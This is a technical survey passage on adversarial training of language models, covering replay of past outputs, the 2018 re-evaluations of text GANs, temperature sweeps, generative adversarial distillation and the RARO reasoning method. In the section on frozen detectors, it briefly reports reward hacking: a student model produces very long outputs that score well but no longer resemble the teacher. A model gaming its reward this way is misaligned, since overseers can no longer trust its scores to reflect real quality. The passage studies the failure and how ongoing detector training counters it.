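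Recent methods for large language models use much more past output. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes cycling and forgetting as common failures. It draws half of its generated examples from a queue of recent samples and half from a "reservoir", a roughly uniform random sample of all outputs so far that passed its correctness check. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) also takes half of its detector's inputs from past output, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* mixes in errors from earlier generators. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines replay with several detector steps per generator update and a limit on the size of each token's reward.

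### Persistent negatives

Ma and colleagues tested replay in adversarial distillation, with the student as the generator. They kept a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons, each pairing the teacher's and the student's responses to the same prompt. Once the pool held enough comparisons, half of every detector batch came from it. The old student responses, which they call "persistent negatives", affected the student only through the detector, because the student's GRPO update used only new responses.

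Replay changes the density ratio whose logarithm gives the detector's best score. The denominator is no longer the current student's probability q but a mixture:

(1 − ρ) · q + ρ · h

Here h is the probability of the response in the pool, and ρ is the share of old comparisons, 0.5 in the experiments.

In Ma and colleagues' example, two kinds of response, A and B, have the same probabilities as the two texts in the earlier example (0.8 and 0.2 for the teacher, the reverse for the current student). Without replay, the best detector's scores for A and B differ by log 16, or 2.77. If recent students produced each kind half the time, the mixture of current and replayed responses is 0.35 A and 0.65 B, and the difference falls to log 7.43, or 2.01. The detector still scores A higher, but the current student's temporary tendency to produce B affects the scores less.

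This smaller gap would not change a GRPO update by itself, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes differences in scale. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, replay affects the student only if it changes the order or relative spacing of the scores. That takes at least three kinds of response. Suppose the student has just stopped inventing answers and begun refusing to answer:

| | Correct answer | Invented answer | Refusal |
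|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Current student | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Recent students (pool) | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Best score without replay | 0.69 | 0.69 | −1.70 |
| Best score with replay | 0.69 | −1.10 | −1.10 |

Without replay, an invented answer scores as well as a correct one, because the current student now produces invented answers less often than the teacher does. The update therefore pushes the student back toward inventing answers, whereas with replay both faults get low scores.

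Old comparisons also introduce a bias. If the student in the two-response example had just reached the teacher's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the pool was still evenly split, the best scores would be 0.21 for A and −0.56 for B. The detector would keep pushing the student towards A after it had matched the teacher, and GRPO would enlarge this small difference into a full-sized update. Ma and colleagues prove that replay makes the reward more accurate if it reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias it adds. Whether real training meets that condition has to be tested experimentally.

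In their experiment, runs with and without replay used the same compute. Old comparisons replaced new ones, so the detector kept the same batch size of 256 and took the same number of steps. Each pair of runs also shared its warm-up checkpoint, data order and settings. The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the teacher data were about 192,000 responses from GPT-5-Chat. The students had one epoch of likelihood training on these responses, then two epochs of adversarial training.

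Three language models then marked the students' answers to four sets of chat prompts. The scores below are averages over the four sets, and 50 again means that the students' answers and the reference answers received equal marks.

| Student | Judge | Before distillation | Likelihood training only | Adversarial, no replay | Adversarial, with replay | Gain from replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
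| Qwen | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 | 2.0 |

The gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points from replay are modest, but adversarial training alone sometimes gained less. With the two Qwen judges, adversarial training without replay improved the Qwen student by at most 0.5 points over likelihood training, and replay added more than twice that. Replay also scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, but these aren't independent tests because the judges scored the same answers. The number of training runs matters more than the number of combinations, and Ma and colleagues used only three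 random seeds for each model family.

They also measured the detector's accuracy on new comparisons before each of 748 updates. An accuracy below 0.5 means the detector preferred the student's response to the teacher's in more than half of the comparisons. This happened six times without replay and once with it. With replay, the lowest accuracy rose from 0.414 to 0.461, and the standard deviation over time fell from 0.087 to 0.068. Average accuracy barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.903.

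Each method was run only once, so the fall from six dips to one could easily be partly chance. Each detector was also paired with its own student, so a smoother curve might mean that the student changed less abruptly, not that the detector forgot less.

The pool's size is another reason to be cautious about the explanation. Ma and colleagues report that 4,096 comparisons cover only 16 training steps, so examples of a fault that disappeared 100 steps ago would have left the pool long before the fault returned. The benefit therefore probably comes more from averaging over several recent students than from long-term memory. A reservoir like the one in *Right in the Right Way* would keep some examples of much older faults, but it would also include many that the student may never produce again.

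### Signs of a cycle

Swings in detector accuracy are the easiest sign of cycling to see, but some movement is healthy. *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recorded the detector's accuracy at the start and end of each adversarial round. It concludes that the generator kept producing harder examples and the detector adapted to them. The rewards also remained spread out, and there was no obvious mode collapse in the rounds it examined, though a cycle longer than those rounds would not have been visible.

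Detector accuracy near chance doesn't show that the models have converged, either. In the Dirac-GAN, the generated sample gets the same score as the real data four times per cycle. Two of these times, the generator matches the real data, but the other two occur when the detector's slope passes through zero while the generator is about as far from the data as it gets.

Faults that disappear and later return are more specific evidence. An experimenter can save generated texts throughout a run and periodically score all of them with the newest detector. If that detector accepts old texts that an earlier one rejected, it has forgotten some of what it learned. If the generator then starts to write such texts again, forgetting is probably contributing to a cycle.

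The best checkpoint may also come in the middle of the run. In the Dirac-GAN with simultaneous steps, the generator is almost exactly right at steps 16 and 47 but further from the target at step 63 than when it started. Finding the good checkpoints requires a test that doesn't use the detector. An early peak in quality can also come from mode collapse or overfitting. Later checkpoints help distinguish cycling from collapse, because quality should partly recover in a cycle but usually stays low after a collapse.

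## Hyperparameter sensitivity in early text GANs and the comparison with likelihood training

In 2016 and 2017, papers that introduced a text GAN usually reported that it beat likelihood training. Three studies in 2018 repeated the comparison more carefully, and none found a text GAN that was clearly better. These results are dated because the generators were small recurrent networks, but they still show how an unstable training method can look better than it is. Several later text GANs were attempts to answer these studies.

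### The settings that matter

Likelihood training depends on a learning rate and a few other settings. A text GAN has these settings for both the generator and the detector, plus others that control how the two interact. Most of these papers call the generator's warm-up "pre-training".

| Setting | Failure at one extreme | Failure at the other |
|---|---|---|
| Length of warm-up | Too short: texts are nearly random and the detector saturates | Too long: the generator overfits the reference text |
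| Detector updates per generator update | Too few: the generator exploits the detector's errors and collapses | Too many: the detector saturates |
| Generator learning rate | Too low: the generator hardly changes after warm-up | Too high: variety drops quickly, or training diverges |
| Detector learning rate | Too low: the scores lag behind the generator | Too high: the detector overfits or saturates |
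| Batch size | Too small: updates are noisy | Too large: extra computation brings little gain |
| Baseline for the reward | Missing: updates are noisy | Averaged over too many past batches: it lags behind current scores |
| Sampling temperature in training | Too low: the generator tries few alternatives | Too high: many samples contain very unlikely tokens |

The settings also interact. Raising the detector's learning rate has much the same effect as giving it more updates, so the best value of one depends on the other. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues searched over ten settings for their text GAN. Testing every combination of only three values per setting would take 59,049 runs. In their best configurations, the detector's learning rate was about 98 times the generator's for news sentences and about 18 times for Wikipedia sentences.

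### Comparing many runs instead of the best one

Reporting only the best run favours unstable methods. Suppose two methods both score 0.30 on average, where lower is better, and their results follow normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.02. The best of 100 runs will score about 0.297 for the stable method and 0.25 for the unstable one, although a typical run is no better with the unstable method.

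In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) ran a random search of up to 100 trials over each model's settings. They then retrained the best settings seven times with different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the random draws during training, and reported means and standard deviations. They also compared the distributions of the 30 best trials for three models and found that the GANs were considerably less stable than the likelihood-trained language model.

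Their search minimised the Fréchet distance between real and generated sentences. A separate network turns each sentence into a vector, and the distance compares the means and spreads of the two sets of vectors. In one dimension, it is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of each set. If the real sentences have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, the distance is 0.25. It can therefore detect lost variety even when the average sentence is right. When Semeniuta and colleagues removed whole topics from a sample of real sentences, the Fréchet distance rose sharply, but BLEU and Self-BLEU missed the loss.

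The models were trained on about 600,000 short English sentences. The GANs were simplified versions of published ones, which made individual techniques easier to compare but means the results aren't exact tests of the originals. Human raters scored samples from 1 to 5 and gave real sentences an average of 4.27.

| Model | BLEU-4 (higher is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Reverse perplexity (lower is better) | Human rating |
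|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.204 | 0.273 ± 0.001 | 80.3 ± 1.7 | 3.37 ± 0.08 |
| SeqGAN, one score per text | 0.225 | 0.316 ± 0.005 | 94.6 ± 1.4 | 3.49 ± 0.22 |
| SeqGAN, one score per token | 0.192 | 0.364 ± 0.010 | 80.7 ± 1.4 | 3.27 ± 0.16 |
| SeqGAN with rollouts | 0.213 | 0.348 ± 0.006 | 106.6 ± 1.5 | 2.78 ± 0.08 |
| LeakGAN, mixed version | 0.210 | 0.352 ± 0.008 | 99.5 ± 3.9 | 3.22 ± 0.15 |
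| Continuous GAN (recurrent) | 0.197 | 1.464 ± 0.087 | 2,273 ± 358 | 1.4 ± 0.1 |

The last row shows why BLEU had misled researchers. The continuous GAN nearly matched likelihood training on BLEU, but its samples included "the children is at a red man man white whiteing". No GAN was convincingly better than likelihood training. The simplest SeqGAN came closest. Its human rating was slightly higher than that of likelihood training, but its reverse perplexity was worse, which suggests that it had lost variety.

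The search also tended to select low learning rates for the generator. The lowest rate after warm-up gave the best results by Fréchet distance, and Semeniuta and colleagues describe that rate as equivalent to no GAN training. BLEU scores did improve with adversarial training, so a search guided by BLEU might have led to different settings.

Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, found the same direction of change with a different measure. They trained SeqGAN on Wikipedia text, one character at a time, and calculated the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each next character. This average was 1.85 bits after warm-up and 1.99 bits after adversarial training, and it got worse as adversarial training continued. Over 100 characters, the difference of 0.14 bits per character adds up to 14 bits, which makes a typical real passage about 16,000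 times less probable under the model. The best language models of the time scored 1.19 bits.

This measure favours likelihood training, which optimises it directly, and like perplexity it can't detect a reduction in exposure bias. The result is good evidence that adversarial training made SeqGAN a worse model of the whole reference distribution, but weaker evidence that its samples were worse.

### The temperature sweep

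A model can gain quality at the cost of variety without any further training. If p_i is the probability of token i, sampling at temperature α changes it to

p_i^(1/α) / Σ_j p_j^(1/α)

A temperature of 0.5 changes token probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The model then makes fewer odd choices and repeats itself more. A GAN that seems to write better sentences than a likelihood-trained model may only have learned a sharper distribution like this one.

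Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, therefore proposed sampling from each model at a range of temperatures and comparing the resulting curves. Take two hypothetical models, scored for errors and repetition, with lower being better for both:

| Temperature | Model A: repetition | Model A: errors | Model B: repetition | Model B: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
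| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

At a temperature of 1.0, model B makes fewer errors but repeats itself more, so neither model is clearly better. The temperature sweep allows a comparison at equal repetition. At a repetition of 0.40, model A has an error score of 0.35 and model B has 0.40. At 0.45, the scores are 0.30 and 0.34. Model A is better at both levels, and lowering its temperature can match model B's quality with less repetition. If model B had an error score of 0.25 at a repetition of 0.45, the curves would cross, and the better model would depend on how much variety the user wanted.

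Caccia and colleagues built a GAN that could combine the main improvements to SeqGAN, including LeakGAN's shared features, a learned baseline, a bonus for randomness and alternating likelihood steps. They ran 300 tuning trials per dataset for the GAN and 50 for the likelihood-trained model. The GAN still did worse than the likelihood-trained model at every level of variety they compared, on both artificial sequences and news sentences, and older GANs also did worse.

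On SeqGAN's artificial test, where lower scores are better, a model trained by likelihood scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1.0 and 5.50 at 0.4, compared with published scores of 8.74 for SeqGAN and 7.04 for LeakGAN. Lowering the temperature therefore improved the score more than new GAN designs had. At a temperature of 0.001, the likelihood-trained model scored even better, 4.58, while producing the same sequence over and over, which confirms that the test does not measure variety.

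Their numbers for news sentences show how to read a real sweep:

| Source | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

This one point beats LeakGAN on both measures. SeqGAN's output was more varied, so the point does not settle that comparison, but the likelihood-trained model was also ahead at higher temperatures. Two of the models in the table score higher than real text on BLEU, which shows a weakness of the measure. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues found that even a simple model based on counts of five-word sequences almost matched real text on BLEU-5, although its sentences made little sense. Caccia and colleagues got the same ranking with scores from separate language models, which makes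 their conclusion more convincing.

They also found that the generator's variety dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began, and that the best GANs had the smallest learning rate and a long warm-up. In 30 runs that differed only in training temperature, higher temperatures led to less variety after training, because a generator can learn to compensate for the temperature. If it learns to write the three tokens above with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 2, sampling it at the normal temperature of 1 gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

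Researchers still commonly measure quality and variety separately. *SOL* (2026) notes that they usually report the perplexity of generated text together with the entropy of the tokens within each text, and that neither metric compares the generated sequences with the data.

### ARAML: training near the reference text

Some of the replies tried to make adversarial training more stable. *ARAML* (Ke, Huang and colleagues, 2019) trains the generator on altered real sentences instead of its own samples. The method chooses how many words to change in a real sentence and where, then uses a language model to pick replacements. The generator learns from the results by likelihood training, with each sentence weighted in proportion to e^D, where D is the detector's score.

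For three sentences with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights are 47%, 32% and 21%. The detector is trained to output 1 for real text and 0 for generated text, and if its scores stay in that range, no sentence can have more than 2.7 times the weight of another. This limit prevents the extreme weights that occurred in MaliGAN. It also makes the method close to likelihood training on slightly altered reference text, so the generator is no longer trained to continue from its own mistakes, although that training was the original reason for using a GAN.

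On image captions, the results were:

| Model | Perplexity of generated text | Reverse perplexity | Self-BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 18.83 ± 0.51 | 38.81 ± 0.97 | 0.419 |
| SeqGAN | 33.07 ± 1.98 | 49.24 ± 2.36 | 0.430 |
| LeakGAN | 11.43 ± 2.74 | 87.54 ± 6.42 | 0.645 |
| ARAML | 26.97 ± 0.55 | 35.79 ± 0.49 | 0.366 |

Lower is better in every column. ARAML's text was more varied but less fluent than text from likelihood training. Only a temperature sweep can resolve this kind of trade-off, and Ke and colleagues didn't run one. ARAML's results varied less between runs than those of the other GANs. However, Ke and colleagues kept the other GANs' original settings because convergence was sensitive to them, and their plot of training stability includes only the best five trials of each method, so it may understate how often any of the methods failed.

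### ScratchGAN: no warm-up

Semeniuta and colleagues had found that, without warm-up, most GANs that sample tokens produced output barely better than random. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained their generator, ScratchGAN, with no warm-up at all, starting from random weights and using only the detector's scores.

The detector reads a text from left to right and, after each token, estimates the probability D that the text so far is real. The token's reward is 2D − 1, and the generator adds the rewards of later tokens, multiplied by a discount once for each step. Suppose the estimates for the last three tokens are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the discount is 0.5. The rewards are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.6, and the total for the first of these tokens is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.55. The generator can therefore still receive useful rewards for a good beginning when later tokens make it obvious that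 the text was generated.

To find out which components mattered, the researchers added them one at a time to a similar GAN. Larger batches helped most, because they made the updates less noisy. Regularising the detector also helped substantially, by keeping it from memorising the training data. The other additions were a moving-average baseline and word vectors from an existing model. Together, the changes reduced the Fréchet distance on news sentences from 0.084 to 0.015. The starting GAN already had a reward for each token, so this ablation doesn't test whether those rewards were necessary.

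ScratchGAN did slightly better than likelihood training on Fréchet distance across a temperature sweep. Samples from likelihood training were more varied when scored with separate language models. ScratchGAN's perplexity on real news sentences was 154, compared with 42 for likelihood training. Model selection favored each method on its own measure, because the researchers chose the ScratchGAN checkpoint with the best Fréchet distance and the likelihood-trained model with the best perplexity. The experiment showed that adversarial training could work from scratch, but gave no reason to prefer it to likelihood training.

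### ColdGANs: restricted sampling

Scialom and colleagues argued that ordinary sampling caused the trouble. Each unlikely token has a small probability, but there are so many that a 20-token sample almost always contains at least one. Such samples make the updates noisy and leave the detector poor at recognising the high-probability texts that the generator produces in practice.

ColdGANs therefore draw training samples at a low temperature. To keep the objective unchanged, they weight each update by the text's probability at the generator's normal temperature divided by its probability at the low temperature. For the three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, the weights are 0.77, 1.53 and 4.6. The rarest token appears less often in the samples, so each appearance gets more weight. Without this correction, the generator could rescale its outputs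 to compensate for the lower temperature, as in Caccia and colleagues' experiment with higher temperatures.

The full method draws mostly by nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step, and mixes in some low-temperature sampling so that every text remains possible. It limits the largest weights and adds a correction for the limit. Scialom and colleagues tested it on T5-small, a pretrained model with 60 million parameters, after ordinary training on each task:

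| Training method | Question generation, BLEU-4 | Summarisation, BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 19.65 | 15.94 |
| GAN, ordinary sampling | 18.84 | 13.23 |
| ColdGAN, temperature 0.2 | 20.23 | 16.04 |
| ColdGAN, nucleus and temperature 0.2 | 20.55 | 16.86 |

In ten training runs of the full method, the standard deviation of BLEU-4 was below 0.09, so variation between seeds does not explain the gain over likelihood training. With the larger BART model, the gains shrank to 0.37 and 0.30. Three people who rated BART's questions scored the ColdGAN version higher for fluency (4.36 out of 5, compared with 3.80) but slightly lower for answerability (4.01, compared with 4.11).

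The ColdGAN experiments responded directly to Caccia and colleagues. On their news dataset, the ordinary GAN did worse than likelihood training, but ColdGANs with a temperature of 0.3 or with nucleus sampling did better along the whole quality-diversity curve. However, the comparison used only BLEU and Self-BLEU.

### TextGAIL: pretrained models on both sides

In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2021) suspected that earlier detectors had been too weak to guide a generator. They used GPT-2 as the generator and RoBERTa, another pretrained language model, as the detector. The detector compared each generated text with a real text for the same prompt. They trained the generator with PPO, and at first 30% of its training texts were human-written and received a fixed high reward.

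In a sweep of temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, TextGAIL did better than likelihood training at writing image captions, writing a sentence from given words and finishing a short story. Human judges preferred TextGAIL to likelihood training by 59.6% to 34.6% on the sentence-writing task and by 60.5% to 23.4% on the story task. TextGAIL did not do significantly better on news sentences, where judges preferred each method in 44.2% of comparisons. Wu, Li and Yu suggest that the detector's rewards were less reliable there because the sentences were longer. An earlier version of the paper, *TextGAIL* (2020), gives their average length as 27 words, compared with about 11 in the other three datasets.

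Pretrained models weren't enough by themselves. SeqGAN with a pretrained generator failed to converge, and TextGAIL diverged without PPO or without the human-written texts. On the sentence task, likelihood training had a BLEU-2 score of 15.74 and TextGAIL about 16.2. TextGAIL's score fell below that of likelihood training when the detector saw one text at a time (13.72) or started from random weights (15.14).

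TextGAIL answers the criticism for short texts with prompts. But it also trains on human-written texts with a fixed reward, which Wu, Li and Yu acknowledge is similar to adding likelihood training, so its gains came from combining adversarial and likelihood training.

### Seeds, settings and switching off the adversary

Critics of text GANs often fail to distinguish three claims: that results vary between seeds, that results vary with hyperparameter settings, and that the best settings turn off adversarial training. Each claim needs its own evidence because a method can have one of these problems without the others.

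Semeniuta and colleagues measured variation between seeds by running each model seven times with identical settings. The standard deviation in Fréchet distance was 0.005 for the simplest SeqGAN and 0.001 for likelihood training. SeqGAN's mean distance was worse by 0.043, which is too large a gap for bad luck with seeds to explain. ScratchGAN varied little, with a mean of 0.018 and a standard deviation of 0.0008 over 50 seeds, and none of its runs collapsed or diverged.

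Changing ScratchGAN's settings produced a standard deviation of 0.0056, seven times that between seeds. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues call this low, but they measured it only within ranges where training worked. The batch size was always 512 or 768, although their ablation had shown that batch size mattered most, and each model had one or two updates per step. Five detector updates per generator update had failed in earlier attempts, as had training on a small dataset. ScratchGAN was therefore stable within a range of settings that took extensive experimentation to find.

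Even a perfectly stable method would do best with the adversary switched off if every adversarial update made the generator slightly worse. *Best Student Forcing* (Sauder, Hu and colleagues, 2020) provides a useful test because it used the same learning rate for every model, so its search couldn't choose a tiny one for the GANs. It otherwise followed Semeniuta and colleagues' protocol of 100 trials and seven repetitions. SeqGAN's Fréchet distance got worse as soon as adversarial training began. Even with ten detectors, which made SeqGAN more stable, the distance ended at 0.192, compared with 0.141 for likelihood training.

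Their own method generates a batch of texts, picks the one that the detectors rate highest, and trains the generator on it as if it were real. With ten detectors, it reached 0.138, a small but statistically significant improvement over likelihood training. Likelihood training was still better in a temperature sweep with BLEU and Self-BLEU. Picking the best of 16 texts worked better than picking the best of 64, which suggests that with more texts to choose from, the detectors' top choice was more often one they had misjudged.

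The claim therefore holds well for SeqGAN and its close relatives, but not for adversarial training in general. Scialom and colleagues tried five learning rates from 0.000002 to 0.0002 and reported results for the middle one, 0.00002, at which ColdGANs improved on likelihood training. A search to test the claim should include the warm-up model as a candidate and give likelihood training as many trials as the GAN. Otherwise, the results won't show whether the adversary improved the model or only did it little harm.

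## Adversarial training of pretrained language models

The recurrent generators in the 2018 comparisons were trained only on one dataset of short texts. A pretrained model already writes fluently when adversarial training begins, so the detector can no longer identify its output by broken grammar. A pretrained detector can also respond to subtler differences, such as whether an answer addresses the question. TextGAIL, which used GPT-2 and short texts, benefited from both. Since late 2025, several groups have tried the same approach with chat models of up to 14 billion parameters, usually with GRPO.

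### Generative adversarial distillation

Chi and colleagues call their method generative adversarial distillation (GAD). It trains an open student model to answer like GPT-5-Chat, using only the teacher's text. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect GPT-5-Chat's responses to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a set of real chatbot conversations.
2. Copy the student to make the detector, and add a layer that turns the model's internal vector at the last token into a single score.
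3. Warm up for one epoch. The student trains by likelihood on the teacher's responses, and the detector learns to score those responses above the student's. The detector starts ten steps earlier.
4. For two more epochs, have the student write eight responses per prompt. GRPO updates the student on the detector's scores, and the detector trains on the same responses, each paired with the teacher's.

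The KL penalty has a weight of only 0.001, so it does little to preserve variety once GRPO has enlarged the differences between scores. Training a 14-billion-parameter student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors.

GPT-4o evaluated the students by writing a reference answer to each test question and marking it alongside the student's answer. A score of 50 again means equal marks. The "other" columns show the average score across three sets of questions from outside LMSYS-Chat.

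| Student | LMSYS: before | LMSYS: likelihood | LMSYS: GAD | Other: before | Other: likelihood | Other: GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

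GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 on LMSYS and 49.8 on the others, so by this measure the largest student performed about as well as its teacher. On the unfamiliar questions, likelihood training barely helped the Qwen students, while GAD improved all five students. Human annotators agreed with the ranking. In almost every comparison, they preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

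The likelihood-trained student shared more word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, but scored lower. Chi and colleagues conclude that a student learns the teacher's local phrasing from likelihood training and its overall style from GAD.

Longer answers may account for part of the GAD students' gain, since GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail. On the LMSYS questions, the GAD students wrote 372 to 439 tokens on average, while the teacher wrote 329 and the likelihood-trained students 318 to 329. The length difference also shows that the GAD students had not matched the teacher's distribution, since a gap of up to a third in average length is easy to detect.

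The choice of checkpoint also affects the results. Chi and colleagues saved the model every 50 steps and picked, for each experiment, the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with an acceptable response length. The adversarial phase produced about 30 checkpoints. If their scores had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best of 30 would look about 0.6 points better than it was. They used the same rule for likelihood training, so much of this inflation should cancel out, but a method whose quality varies more between checkpoints benefits more from the rule. Results selected this way also don't show whether answers grew too long during part of a run.

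The Qwen students' gains of about 1.5 points are probably too large to come from selection alone. The Llama students' gains of 0.5 and 0.6 points on LMSYS are less certain. Adversarial training without replay also produced small gains in part of Ma and colleagues' later experiment, which is another reason to be cautious about the size of the effect.

### Warm-up and the balance between the players

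Chi and colleagues changed one part of GAD at a time:

| Student | Version | LMSYS | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No generator warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No detector warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14B detector | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Likelihood training only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Full GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Detector scores each response alone | 47.9 | 46.4 |
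| Qwen2.5-3B | 7B detector | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Likelihood training only | 47.5 | 46.2 |

Without a detector warm-up, GAD did worse than likelihood training alone. The student had already trained for an epoch on the teacher's responses, while the detector started from the original Qwen model and had not been trained to compare responses. The detector's early scores were therefore close to arbitrary, but GRPO still turned them into full-sized updates.

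Performance fell less when both models started from the original Qwen model, without warm-up, than when only the generator was warmed up. Chi and colleagues attribute the drop without any warm-up to saturation, because the generator's answers were easy to tell from GPT-5-Chat's. The comparison suggests that the balance between the two models matters as well as the amount of warm-up, although single runs can't establish this.

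A larger detector didn't help. For the 3-billion-parameter student it lowered the score by about a point, which fits the idea that a more capable detector saturates sooner. For the 7-billion-parameter student the differences of 0.3 and 0.1 could easily be noise. Chi and colleagues recommend equal sizes, but they didn't test a detector smaller than the student, so their runs show only that making it larger didn't help. Metz and colleagues saw the opposite in small image GANs, where doubling the size of a detector much smaller than the generator helped a great deal, so presumably a detector can be too small as well as too large.

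The choice of loss mattered about as much as detector size. The usual classifier loss trains the detector to score every teacher response above the same threshold for all prompts, while the pairwise loss only trains it to score the teacher's response above the student's response to the same prompt. On the unfamiliar questions, GAD with the classifier loss was hardly better than likelihood training.

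### What happens when the detector stops learning

Chi and colleagues tried a simpler design, in which the detector is trained once and then used as a fixed reward. They trained the student for its warm-up epoch, froze it, and trained a detector on its output for two epochs. Then they froze the detector and trained the student against it.

After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The detector had been trained only on the warm-up student's responses, so its scores for very different responses were unreliable. In GAD, such responses become training examples for the detector, which learns to score them lower. GAD ran for well over a thousand adversarial steps without a comparable failure.

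Wong's spam experiment was an early case of the same problem, in which the generator produced strings of business words. A pretrained generator can exploit a fixed score less crudely, often through length. Freezing the detector does not always ruin training, though. The fixed judge in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* helped its student, perhaps because the judge was a large general-purpose model rather than a classifier trained on one student's output.

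### A detector that may declare a tie

*Escaping the Verifier* extends the approach from imitating a chatbot's answers to teaching a model to reason. Its method, RARO, trains the model on expert answers alone, without worked reasoning or a program to check results.

Likelihood training is awkward here. A model that reasons before it answers could reach the same answer through an enormous number of reasoning traces, and the answer's probability is the sum over all of them. RARO replaces the sum with a learned reward r(a, q) for answer a to question q. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best generator for a given reward is

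π*(a | q) = π_ref(a | q) · e^(r(a, q)/β) / Z(q)

This is the formula from the discussion of mode collapse, with π_ref as the reference model and Z(q) as the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The next step is to choose the reward so that this generator gives the expert answers a high probability. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the reward's weights gives

(1/β) · (E_expert[∇r] − E_π*[∇r])

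The first term comes from r/β and the second from log Z. The update raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of the generator's own answers, as detector training does. So in this idealised setting, the adversarial game does likelihood training without having to compute the intractable sum. The derivation assumes that the generator is always optimal for the current reward and that the detector scores one answer at a time. The version that worked best meets neither assumption, so the derivation motivates the method but guarantees little about it.

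In that version, the detector reads an expert answer and a generated answer to the same question, reasons in writing, and then picks the expert's or declares a tie. On two of the three tasks, the rewards are:

| Detector's verdict | Detector's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the generated answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

A detector that chooses and is right with probability c earns an average reward of c, so it does better to declare a tie whenever c is below 0.55. Ties also remove noise from the generator's reward. If 16 generated answers are all as good as the expert's, a detector forced to choose would in effect guess at random on each, and the update would reinforce about half of them for no reason. Ties give all 16 the same reward and produce no update. The Turing-test reward in *Qwen-AgentWorld* had this problem with near-identical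 outputs.

In RARO, one language model is both the generator and the detector. A single GRPO update trains it in both roles, and two coefficients set how much each role contributes. RARO also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation and its averaging over tokens. RARO's replay store keeps all past answers.

### Results on three tasks

In the Countdown task, the model combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. DeepMath contains about 103,000 general maths problems with known answers. For poetry, GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each of about 40,000 published poems, and later judged whether the model's poem was better than the original. The table gives accuracy on Countdown and DeepMath, and the win rate against the published poems, all in per cent.

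| Task | Model size | Likelihood training | Best rival without a checker | RARO | Reinforcement learning with an exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 40.7 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath | 1.5B | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath | 3B | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
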